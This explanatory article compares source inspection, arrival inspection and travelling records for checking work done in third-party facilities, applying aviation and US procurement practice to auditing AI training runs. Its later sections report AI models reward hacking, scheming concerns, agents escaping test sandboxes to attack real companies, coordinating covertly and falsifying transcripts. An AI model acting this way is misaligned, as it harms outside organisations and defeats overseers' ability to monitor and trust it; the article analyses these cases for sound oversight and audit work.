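# Verifying work done in third-party facilities: checks during production, inspection on arrival, and records that travel with the product

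## The parties, the work and the three ways of checking it

A company that needs an aircraft part, a medicine or a large computation often pays another firm to produce it, or rents that firm's plant and produces it there. Whoever relies on the result must then check whether the work met its specification, the written list of what the product must be and how it must be made. Inspectors in aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and arms control have worked on this problem for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence now face it too, because some of the largest models are produced in other companies' data centres. A third-party facility is a plant or data centre whose operator is neither answerable for the work nor relying on it.

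Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for ninety days in a cloud company's data centre and trains a language model there. The developer has promised its buyer, a national health service, that no patient records went into the training and that the whole job stayed under a fixed amount of computation. An auditor has to say whether the developer kept both promises. The training run is the computation that produces the model from data, code and a starting state. Its main product is a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, often hundreds of billions of them. By the time the auditor starts, the run may have ended weeks ago and the chips may be running another customer's job.

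### Who can see what

The developer sees the most, since its engineers chose the data, wrote the code and set up the logging software. But they generally do not know who walked up to the racks or what the machines next to theirs were doing.

The cloud company operates the facility, so it knows which machines the developer rented and for how long, how much electricity they drew and how much traffic crossed the network. It cannot tell from this what the job was for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs through their chips, Shavit (2023) observes that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse look alike from outside, since both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

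The operator may be able to read the memory of its own machines. Confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep code and data encrypted while a machine works on them, would make that much harder. But in May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in its summary *AViD Workshop 2026* that current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training. So a tenant's secrecy probably depends more on contracts and access rules than on cryptography.

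The buyer starts with only what the developer delivers and what the developer writes about it. Often the buyer doesn't get the weights, only an account for sending the model questions, and can't tell without further proof whether the model that answers is the one that was tested. A regulator is in much the same position, except that it may have legal power to demand documents. The auditor has no access by default and needs a contract or a legal order to see any log or enter any facility. Outside evaluators often have limited visibility into how developers build AI models, according to the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary.

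Shavit reduces these parties to two, a Prover who wants to show compliance and a Verifier who checks it. His Prover both owns the chips and trains the model, but when a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the two firms share that role. The cloud company would have to install any logging software on the chips, while the developer would have to keep the record of data and settings. This may help an auditor, since both firms would have to agree on a false story, but only if they are reasonably independent of each other.

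There is some reason to doubt that condition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in April 2026 that Amazon's cloud business AWS is its "primary training and cloud provider" and that it uses over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Amazon put Anthropic's commitment under their agreement at more than $100 billion over ten years. Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic that month, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and may add up to $20 billion more. Amazon's meters could contradict Anthropic's records, but Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and earns more when Anthropic uses more computing.

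A second case is OpenAI, which says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained its model GPT-5.5 at a site in Abilene, Texas, that runs on Oracle's cloud infrastructure. The company does not say in that document who owns the buildings. The owner, cloud operator and tenant may be three different firms, each with part of the evidence. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) at its Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far.

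Developers may rent data centres for purposes other than training. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all of the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs, mainly to serve paying users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic also has compute deals with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, and with Fluidstack, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. An auditor may first have to establish which of these deals supplied the chips for the training run being checked.

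### Source, arrival and records

Source inspection means checking at the maker's premises, during the work or before shipment. According to an undated course handout from Purdue University, the inspectors may be the customer's staff, government staff or a subcontractor of the customer. The handout warns that source inspection is very expensive when the customer sends its own staff, and that it can delay delivery. It recommends source inspection where the contract requires it, where the supplier is new or weak, or where the supplier owns test equipment that is very costly, sophisticated or large. A data centre with 10,000 AI chips easily meets the last condition, because few buyers have another one in which to repeat the work.

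An inspector at the source may have the power to stop the job or may only watch. At a hold point, work may not continue until an inspector releases it. The fullest form of source inspection for AI is a training-run assessment. Outside reviewers examine checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run), training data and developer decisions while the run is under way, as well as the final model.

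In arrival inspection, which manufacturers call receiving inspection, the receiver checks the product after delivery with its own instruments. The receiver can examine every item, take a sample, or skip some lots. With a model, the buyer tests the delivered weights or, if it gets no weights, the model's answers.

Travelling records are the certificates, logs and other documents that a maker delivers with a product as evidence of how it was made. A simple example is the certificate of compliance, a legal document in which an officer of the supplier signs that the parts fully comply with the contract. AI developers already issue loosely similar records. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the European Union's AI Act, the company ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens" for text, a token being a word or a piece of one. That is the highest box on the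 form, so a developer with eleven trillion tokens would tick the same box as one with a hundred trillion. OpenAI names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes most of the rest by category. It says the disclosures on data types and quantities also apply to all later releases of the model. Even if the developer filled in a form like this honestly, a health service could not use it to settle its question about patient records.

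The more familiar phrase "on-site inspection" is ambiguous because "site" means different places in different trades. In construction, it is where the building goes up, so an inspector who visits the steel mill is working off-site. In arms control, the site belongs to the inspected party. Shavit recalls, for example, that Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties. Writers on AI have adopted the arms-control sense, and their site is the data centre. "Source" and "arrival" define the place by its relation to the product, so their meaning stays the same across trades.

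Shavit suggests that a data centre unwilling to admit inspectors could send sampled chips to a neutral site for examination. This arrangement fits neither word well, because a piece of the production machinery travels while the product stays in place.

### The weld

Whether a weld between two steel pipes will hold for thirty years depends on how hot the metal became, how quickly it cooled, whether the filler rods had taken up moisture, and other factors that leave little trace on the surface. X-rays and ultrasound find many cracks and cavities, but they do not directly measure toughness, and the usual tests for toughness destroy the joint. Quality engineers therefore treat many welds as a special process, a production step whose result nobody can fully verify by inspecting the finished product. They have the welder make trial pieces beforehand and break those, then control and record the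 heat, the speed and the rods during the real job.

There is a fair case that AI training is a special process, at least for some promises, because the weights are numbers that don't list what went into them, and it is hard to establish how much of a run's history survives in them. Unlike a weld, however, a calculation can in principle be repeated. The answer may also differ between lines of one specification, much as buyers under nuclear procurement rules choose a check for each important characteristic. A promise about test scores concerns the finished model, which the buyer can test, while the promises about patient records and total computation concern the training run.

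### What a training run leaves behind

Engineers begin a run by gathering text, images and other material, removing duplicates and filtering out what they do not want. Collection can continue until shortly before release. OpenAI dates the newest data for Astra to as late as 6 August 2026 and put the model on the European market on 3 September. An auditor who checked a list of files at the start could miss data added later.

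The code and the settings come next. The settings, or hyperparameters, control things like the size of each adjustment to the weights. One of them is the random seed, a number from which the software derives all its "random" choices, including the starting weights.

Pre-training is the longest stage. The software gives the model a batch of text, has it predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so the software splits the weights into shards and gives each chip its own. It also saves a checkpoint periodically, if only because a crash would otherwise erase weeks of work.

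Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant and produces the final weights. The developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers by human experts. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. This stage is awkward to audit because much of the training material does not exist until the run produces it. The grader is also part of the training recipe. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training.

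| Step | Evidence it creates | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The files, source lists, licences, filter settings | Developer; suppliers keep their own contracts |
| Code and settings | Dated versions of the code, hyperparameters, random seed | Developer |
| Pre-training | Error curves and crash logs | Developer |
| | Chip-hours, power draw, network traffic | Facility operator |
| Post-training | Example answers, instructions to the people who wrote them | Developer; outside data vendors in part |
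| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, attempts, scores, versions of the grader | Developer |
| Checkpoints | Saved weights with times | Developer, often on the operator's storage |
| Final weights | The model itself | Developer; the buyer only if the contract includes them |

The later stages also use machines, so the operator's meters keep running. But the developer holds nearly all the information about content, and it has reasons to restrict access to it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI encrypted checkpoints of Astra and tightened access controls on them after its agents attacked another company's systems. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that an auditor can read a checkpoint only with the developer's cooperation.

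Shavit calls the essential records of a training run a training transcript, T = {M, D, W}. M is the hyperparameters, including the seed, D is the training data in the order the model received them, and W is the run's intermediate results, such as checkpoints. He reasons that M and D determine the weights almost completely, so a developer should find it very hard to construct a false M or D that leads to the true weights. He calls this plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

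### Counting, sealing and signing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. Shavit lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One Nvidia H100 chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to complete that many.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A developer can give an auditor the hash of a checkpoint today and the checkpoint itself next year, and the auditor can confirm that it is the same file.

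A digital signature is a string computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the file or signed it with a different key.

A developer can hash and sign a false log as easily as an accurate one, so the auditor learns only who signed the log and that nobody has altered it since. Two further kinds of evidence are meant to show more directly what work was done. Attestation is a statement about which code or configuration a piece of hardware is running, signed with a key inside the chip rather than by an employee. Replay means repeating part of a recorded computation to see whether it gives the recorded result.

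Both start from declared work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the task of confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules from the task of confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared work is computation or production done in a facility but left out of its records. The basic test for it is compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a facility had available with the chip-hours its declared work required.

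In the health-service case the facility had 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's logs account for 18 million, 3.6 million are missing. Assuming the chips are H100s that reach 40 per cent of the speed given above, which is an ordinary assumption, the missing chip-hours would be enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about sixteen times the compute used to train GPT-3. Crashes, repairs and abandoned experiments also use chip-hours, so the gap alone doesn't prove a breach. A perfect match wouldn't rule one out either, because a developer with several suppliers could have done the extra work in another supplier's facility.

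## The case for checking while the work is done

An observer in the data centre during the health-service run might know what became of the 3.6 million missing chip-hours. They equal fifteen days' work for all 10,000 chips, so she might remember a long power failure or another job running. The auditor who comes a month later has to reconstruct what happened from logs. People who favour source inspection start from cases like this, where a fact is easy to observe during the job and hard to establish afterwards.

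Supporters of checking during production also argue that it makes repairs cheaper. If a mechanic sets a rivet badly, the next person on the line can replace it in minutes, but someone who finds it two months later may have to take out wiring and insulation first. *Boeing expects more changes at supplier Spirit Aero as merger approaches* (Rosenblatt, 2025) quotes Doug Ackerman, Boeing's vice president of quality for commercial aircraft, who wants every inspection as close as possible to the original work. The worker who made the mistake then hears about it while still doing the same job.

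An inspector who finds a fault during production can also stop the work. If the buyer doesn't find the fault until delivery, a buyer with customers waiting and no spare product may be tempted to accept the faulty goods.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also gives several examples from AI training. In February 2026 the company's engineers noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the assigned task. They discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had noticed a similar tendency only late in training.

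Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. A buyer of the finished model would have no obvious way to tell why its written reasoning looked tidy.

In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and graders that the model trains on) for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks, and put them back only after repair. In all of these examples the developer inspected its own work, so they show that problems could be seen during the runs, but not that an outsider would have seen them. However, Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use, and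 an inspector with no deadline to meet might have decided differently.

### Hold points and witness points

In heavy industry, the buyer and the manufacturer usually agree in advance when an inspector will check the work and what the inspector may do. They write this into an inspection and test plan, a table that covers the job stage by stage. Each row gives what to check, the acceptable result, the record to keep and the buyer's role in the check.

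The strictest part is a hold point, which the inspector normally releases with a signature. At a witness point, the maker must tell the inspector when the step will happen, but may go ahead if nobody comes. For less important steps the buyer only reviews the record later. A simplified plan for the pipe weld described earlier might look like this:

| Stage | What to check | Record | Buyer's part |
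|---|---|---|---|
| Trial weld | Strength and toughness of test pieces | Laboratory report | Hold |
| Pipe ends in position | Gap, alignment, cleanliness | Signed checklist | Hold |
| Welding | Heat, speed, dryness of the rods | Welder's log | Witness |
| X-ray | Cracks and cavities | X-ray images | Review |
| Pressure test | Leaks | Gauge readings | Witness |

The second row is a hold point because the first layer of metal will cover the pipe ends, and inspecting them after that would mean cutting the joint open. Hold points make sense just before a step that hides evidence or makes a mistake much more expensive, but not everywhere, since each one can leave a crew and a crane idle if the inspector is delayed. A witness point avoids that delay, but a maker with something to hide may schedule the step for a day when the inspector can't come.

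Stopping a training run is expensive too. A one-day hold on the health-service run would idle 10,000 chips, losing 240,000 chip-hours, or a little over 1 per cent of the job. Checkpoints could reduce the loss because a training run, unlike a weld, can be returned to an earlier state. The developer can let the run continue while the inspector examines a checkpoint, and go back to that checkpoint if the inspector objects. The developer then loses only the computing done since, as Anthropic lost its three days.

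### Boeing moves its inspection to Wichita

In early 2024, Spirit AeroSystems was a separate company that built fuselages for Boeing's 737 in Wichita, Kansas, and sent them by rail to Renton, Washington, where Boeing completed the aircraft. Boeing had sold the Wichita business in 2005 and has since bought it back.

Boeing used to accept fuselages with scores of known defects and repair them in Renton while other work went on around them, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing's New Traveled Work Process Is Key To Its Rate Ramp-Up Plans*. The industry calls these unfinished jobs traveled work because they move down the line with the aircraft. In one such job, Boeing's mechanics opened a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, to reach five rivets that Spirit had installed incorrectly. Nobody properly documented the job or put back the four bolts that held the plug, and later inspections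 did not catch the missing bolts. The plug stayed in place for 153 flights with Alaska Airlines and blew off on the next one, on 5 January 2024.

Boeing's own staff left out the bolts in Renton, so an inspector in Wichita could not have seen that they were missing. The inspector could, however, have caught the faulty rivets before the fuselage left Wichita, and staff in Renton would not have had to open the door plug to repair them.

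On 25 January Boeing told Spirit that, starting by 1 March, every fuselage would need an inspection before it left the factory. Rosenblatt reports that the two companies cleared space in a neighbouring building and set up seven inspection positions, later nine, though Aviation Week puts the number at about a dozen. Boeing sent 200 engineers, and Spirit provided twice as many workers. According to the trade journal AJOT, Boeing's inspectors were told not to sign off on a fuselage until it was free of imperfections.

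Boeing (2024) told investors in July that it had moved its Renton fuselage inspection to Wichita and now had almost three times as many inspectors at Spirit as before January. So Boeing already had inspectors there when it was accepting fuselages with scores of defects. The additional inspectors probably helped, but the power to keep a fuselage in Wichita may have mattered more. Holding fuselages there also disrupted supply. By Boeing's account, the number of clean fuselages coming from Spirit fell dramatically in the first few months and then steadily improved.

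In mid-2024 Elizabeth Lund, then in charge of quality at Boeing, said that the change had cut defects by 80 per cent. In early 2026 another Boeing executive, Ihssane Mounir, put the fall at roughly 60 per cent since the extra inspections began, according to Ryan's *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements*. Both figures are Boeing's own, and there is no control group, such as a second fuselage supplier without the new inspectors. Boeing also slowed its production lines and improved its training in the meantime, and either might have reduced mistakes. The reports don't define a defect, so quality may have slipped between 2024 and 2026, or Boeing may have counted defects differently.

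The 80 per cent fall also doesn't show that anyone at Spirit learned to make better fuselages. Lund gave the figure while describing the fuselages that reached Renton, and Renton would see the same fall if Spirit's workers made as many mistakes as before but the inspectors in Wichita caught four out of five. That would still be useful to Boeing, because repairs are easier in Wichita.

Ackerman seems to accept this. Inspectors at the Wichita station examine completed fuselages at the end of Spirit's line, before shipment rather than during the work. He wants to move the inspections further back into production and eventually remove the final station, once the data show it is safe. Boeing has also kept its second inspection in Renton to find defects missed in Wichita and damage from the train journey. During a 2024 press tour, Boeing's 737 chief pointed out a slight dimple that her workers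 had marked with orange tape on a fuselage newly arrived from Wichita.

Boeing introduced something like hold points in its own factory too. Each of the ten stations on the 737 line has "move-ready criteria", the critical jobs that workers must finish before an aircraft moves on. The third station has six, including installing four flight-deck panels. Managers can approve an exception, and they will be more tempted to do so as the production rate rises. In mid-2024 a stopped line did little harm, because each of the three main lines was building about eight aircraft a month, against a maximum of 20 or 21.

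### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes assessing the post-training of the most capable AI models for a fault that is much harder to recognise than a bad rivet is for Boeing's inspectors. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want while concealing its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it times its misbehavior well, doing nothing blatant while the developers have effective oversight, and if its reasoning is obscure enough that evaluators can't work out how it would have acted in other circumstances.

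Suppose that halfway through post-training, a model writes that it should please its graders until nobody is watching. Further training might remove the goal, or it might only stop the model from writing about it. The two models could look alike in tests, and a reviewer who had never seen the earlier checkpoint might not know to ask whether the goal was still there.

Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training than at the end, but it is "very uncertain" about this. It acknowledges that scheming might also emerge in a way that nobody can detect at any stage. Because nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in practice, even an assessor with perfect access would not know exactly how to test for one. Apollo thinks the assessments are worthwhile even if their advantage is only plausible. That is reasonable for access that takes little effort to provide, but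 less obviously so for more intrusive access.

The first tier is checkpoint evaluations, which could show that a tendency such as power-seeking rose partway through training and then stopped being visible. In the simpler version, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the transcripts. In the better version, the evaluator can question the checkpoints through an online interface and follow up on anything odd. Either way, the evaluator needs the raw chains of thought, which competitors could use in bulk to train rival models. Apollo suggests keeping the analysis on machines that the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them.

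They could not show whether the model had behaved that way on its actual training tasks and been rewarded for it. To find out, Apollo proposes data inspections, in which the assessor reads the example answers, the reinforcement-learning environments and the model's recorded attempts. One broken dataset might have taught the model to game its training, which should be fairly easy to fix. Or the cause might be a general pressure across hundreds of environments, which would be much more serious. Apollo worries that a developer's own staff will have an incentive to settle on the first explanation.

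Data inspections are harder to arrange because they reveal trade secrets that fit in a sentence or two. A limit on outgoing data won't help once the assessor has read such a secret, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting small, either by examining only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or by practising on an old run whose secrets have lost much of their value. The developer could also run the assessor's automated searches itself and return only the scores, but the assessor would probably need some raw data to write good searches.

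A process review covers the developer's decisions. Whenever engineers saw something wrong and went back to an earlier checkpoint, added data or repaired a grader, they would write down what they saw and did. Each repair might be sensible by itself, but repeatedly responding to alarming reasoning by adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning may have much the same effect as training the model to hide its thoughts. A reviewer could see that pattern only from the sequence of decisions.

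Apollo expects process reviews to be easier to arrange than data inspections, since the developer could hand over a partly redacted log. The larger problem is that nobody yet knows how much of this patching is acceptable. The developer also writes the log about itself, so the assessor in this tier is again relying partly on paperwork. If the assessor also has the first kind of access, comparing the log with the checkpoints before and after a decision would help.

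These assessments could run alongside training, unlike tests just before release, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases. Early on, Apollo would probably leave them out of the release schedule. In an inspection plan, they would be witness points or reviews, which can't stop the training run. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested testing a model during training if it exceeds the best previous scores on general benchmarks, which could help decide when to run the assessments.

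### Test environments that were open to the internet

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of hacking ability. The developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied instead on a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep the models off the internet. Most of this happened in testing, but a training run poses the same verification problem, because someone depends on a condition inside a facility and has to know whether it holds.

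Anthropic hired a contractor, Irregular, to provide some of its test environments. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it told the Claude models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but that they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this when the tests began. In six runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations, and in most cases they believed these systems were part of the exercise.

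The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own, and had identified all three by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every internet path before the tests would have helped to find the problem sooner.

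Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six, about one in 23,500. An auditor who drew 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Before the first run, somebody could have found the fault in a minute by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine. The transcripts were still valuable, since a search of all of them found the incidents, but that search came about three months after the first incident and only because another company's trouble prompted it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote a former Pentagon official, Gregory Allen, who makes the same complaint, that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking and that nobody knows how many others there have been.

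*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, also says that internet access was unintentionally available. It traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. In Irregular's scenario, its engineers had invented a company name that they believed matched no real firm, but it matched a little-known real web domain. Irregular now wants to review and revalidate its tests before each run, because someone may register a domain that matches a name that was safe when the engineers chose it. An outside expert quoted by The Record objected that no outside reader could test anything in Irregular's post, which has no dates and no criteria for verifying the improvements.

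Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a model internet access. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, names OpenAI as a third client whose models compromised real systems in Irregular's tests, and adds that Irregular declined to say whether there were others. A client that inspected only its own systems would have been unlikely to learn of a fault it shared with its competitors.

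The best-known incident had a different cause. OpenAI ran the environment itself, and reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox. But the sandbox was connected to an internal store of software packages, which could reach the internet and had flaws OpenAI didn't know about. Agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) used these flaws to get out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs, but not in these tests.

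OpenAI had also not established that the tasks were possible. None of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, likewise found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. The three investigators came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. By their count, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

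In one evaluation, agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 per cent of transcripts, though only on a small scale. An inspector relying on those transcripts alone would have been reading records that the inspected system could alter. This supports using measurements that the model cannot access, whether someone takes them during the work or stores them for later.

OpenAI was slow to discover its agents' role in the attack, considering how many signs it had. The technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary gives the dates. An agent first left a message for others in the package store on 12 May, during a training run. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the disallowed access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised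 that there was no need to stop the tests. The agents' activity broke the package store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, tightened the controls and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, after another security alert.

One of that summer's incidents did not involve a faulty sandbox, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model took unauthorised actions. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, lists one more case of a faulty sandbox, in which the model Kimi K3 reached outside resources.

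Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the test environment's isolation before each evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the tasks are solvable. These checks are effectively hold points, although the firm that built the environment also decides whether the work can proceed.

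### Could a test of the finished model have caught it?

Apollo published its proposal three days before the agents regained internet access, so its argument isn't based on the Hugging Face incident. The incident is still a useful test of the claim that checks on a final checkpoint are not enough, and especially of the stronger claim that such checks could not have caught this case.

The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have covered it. Agents had already broken out during training runs in May. The attack itself took place during a test, so the testing was the dangerous step.

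But Apollo's case for looking at earlier checkpoints depends on the evidence fading before training ends, and in this case it didn't. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then went ahead, so the model was neither competently covert nor hard to read, in Apollo's terms. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such tasks, and found that the tendency can drop more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An evaluator with a sealed environment and the right test could therefore probably have caught the problem in a finished model, but one who tested only the normal product might well have missed it. Experiments on auditing finished models provide some evidence of how often evaluators find the right test.

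The weaker claim, that a check during training could have caught it earlier, has better support. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both increased during the run. Inspecting the data might have shown this weeks before the attack, but OpenAI's review used monitors it had improved with hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not cover the earlier training incidents, so nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this finding. According to The Decoder, METR now wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular reinforcement-learning runs. They can do that only if the developer has kept the attempts and scores from those runs.

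More observers probably would not have been enough either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. Depending on its terms of work, an outside assessor might have pressed the matter harder than the on-call staff did in June, but Apollo's proposal gives the assessor no authority to stop a run. OpenAI has since changed its own rule for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

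## The case for inspecting what arrives

A buyer who inspects goods on arrival needs much less help from the maker than one who inspects at the plant. For a plant inspection, the maker has to tell her when a step will happen, let her in and often lend her the gauges. On arrival, she can choose the test without revealing it before the goods arrive, and use her own staff and instruments. If the maker's thermometer reads two degrees low, every check at the plant that relies on it will have the same error, but the buyer's thermometer probably won't.

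Inspection on arrival also reveals less of the maker's confidential information. An inspector in the plant may see the recipe and perhaps another customer's order, whereas someone who tests the finished product learns mainly how well it works. AI developers care about this because their training data contains trade secrets. Testing can still reveal some secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who see the probabilities a model assigns to words can work out details of its architecture. But that takes deliberate effort, and someone who only asks the model questions learns much less about how the developer built it.

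Some faults arise only after the product leaves the plant. A fuselage can get dented on the train, which is one reason Boeing kept its second inspection in Renton, and a dishonest carrier can swap a good part for a cheap copy. If the product is a file of model weights, the buyer can check for such changes very easily by comparing its hash with the hash of the file the auditor tested.

The buyer mainly wants a product that works, and she can measure that directly. A factory's tidiness doesn't show whether its brake pads will last or wear through in a month. If she judges only the pads, she can use the same test on a new supplier whose methods she doesn't understand, and the maker can change its methods without asking her. If the pads fail, the maker can't reply that her inspector approved the work during production.

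This argument is strong for brake pads, which a laboratory can wear out in a few days. It is weaker for a pipe weld that has to last thirty years, and weaker still when the buyer cares about how the product was made. The health service can test a model's medical answers, but it also has to check the promise about patient records.

### Source or destination in US procurement

Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs whether US federal agencies inspect purchases at source or on arrival ("at destination" in the FAR). The current text, *FAR Overhaul*, gives conditions for each. The table below applies the main conditions to the health service's model, as if the service were a US agency receiving the weights.

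| Condition in Part 46 | Where to inspect | Does it hold for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing elsewhere would mean uneconomical disassembly or destructive testing | Source | No, because the buyer can copy the weights and experiment on the copy |
| Making and shipping a bad product, or correcting it late, would cause considerable loss | Source | Probably, since a repair may take weeks of retraining |
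| Special instruments exist only at source | Source | Only for repeating the training run, which needs thousands of chips |
| Inspection during the work is essential | Source | Perhaps, for the promises about patient records and total computation |
| The necessary test equipment exists only at destination | Destination | In part, since only the health service holds the patient records to test with |
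| The goods are off the shelf and need no technical inspection | Destination | No |

Agencies must also inspect at source if inspecting elsewhere would ruin costly special packing. They inspect at destination when they buy perishable food for use within the United States, brand-name goods for resale in military shops, or services performed there. Both lists end by allowing for any other case in the government's interest, so officials have plenty of room for judgment.

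Under the same regulation, measuring and testing the finished item is enough for a simple product. A complex product has qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", which the contractor has to establish step by step through controls on purchasing, manufacture and assembly. American procurement officials therefore accept the case for arrival inspection only for qualities that can be checked on the finished item.

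Under Part 46, the receiver nevertheless has some work to do in almost every case. When the government has inspected goods elsewhere, it doesn't normally repeat the inspection at destination, but its staff should still look for missing items, transit damage, and possible substitution or fraud. The government can also reserve certain tests for itself, such as firing samples of ammunition, because suppliers and commercial laboratories rarely have the equipment. An agency that rejects goods has to tell the contractor why promptly, because otherwise the law may in some cases treat it as having accepted them.

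The official code still contains the older wording of this text, as *Subpart 46.4* in its March 2026 edition, but agencies follow the overhauled wording under "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the code. The Defense Department has used the new text since 1 February 2026 under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted deviations of this kind. By late September the council that writes the regulation had proposed eight of the twelve rules that would make the overhaul permanent. The National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) lists the second group of four, which does not include Part 46. The difference between the versions matters little for the place of inspection,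 because both set the same conditions and the main change is from "shall" to "must".

Older changes had more effect. Agencies had to inspect at source under every contract with a "higher-level" quality requirement, such as a full quality-management system, until a rule in the Federal Register ended this in February 1999. The DoD now tells its officers not to require source inspection for orders below $400,000, with exceptions such as technically demanding products that have critical characteristics. This suggests that the government finds source inspection too expensive for routine purchases, but it doesn't suggest that arrival inspection catches the same faults.

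### How many items to test

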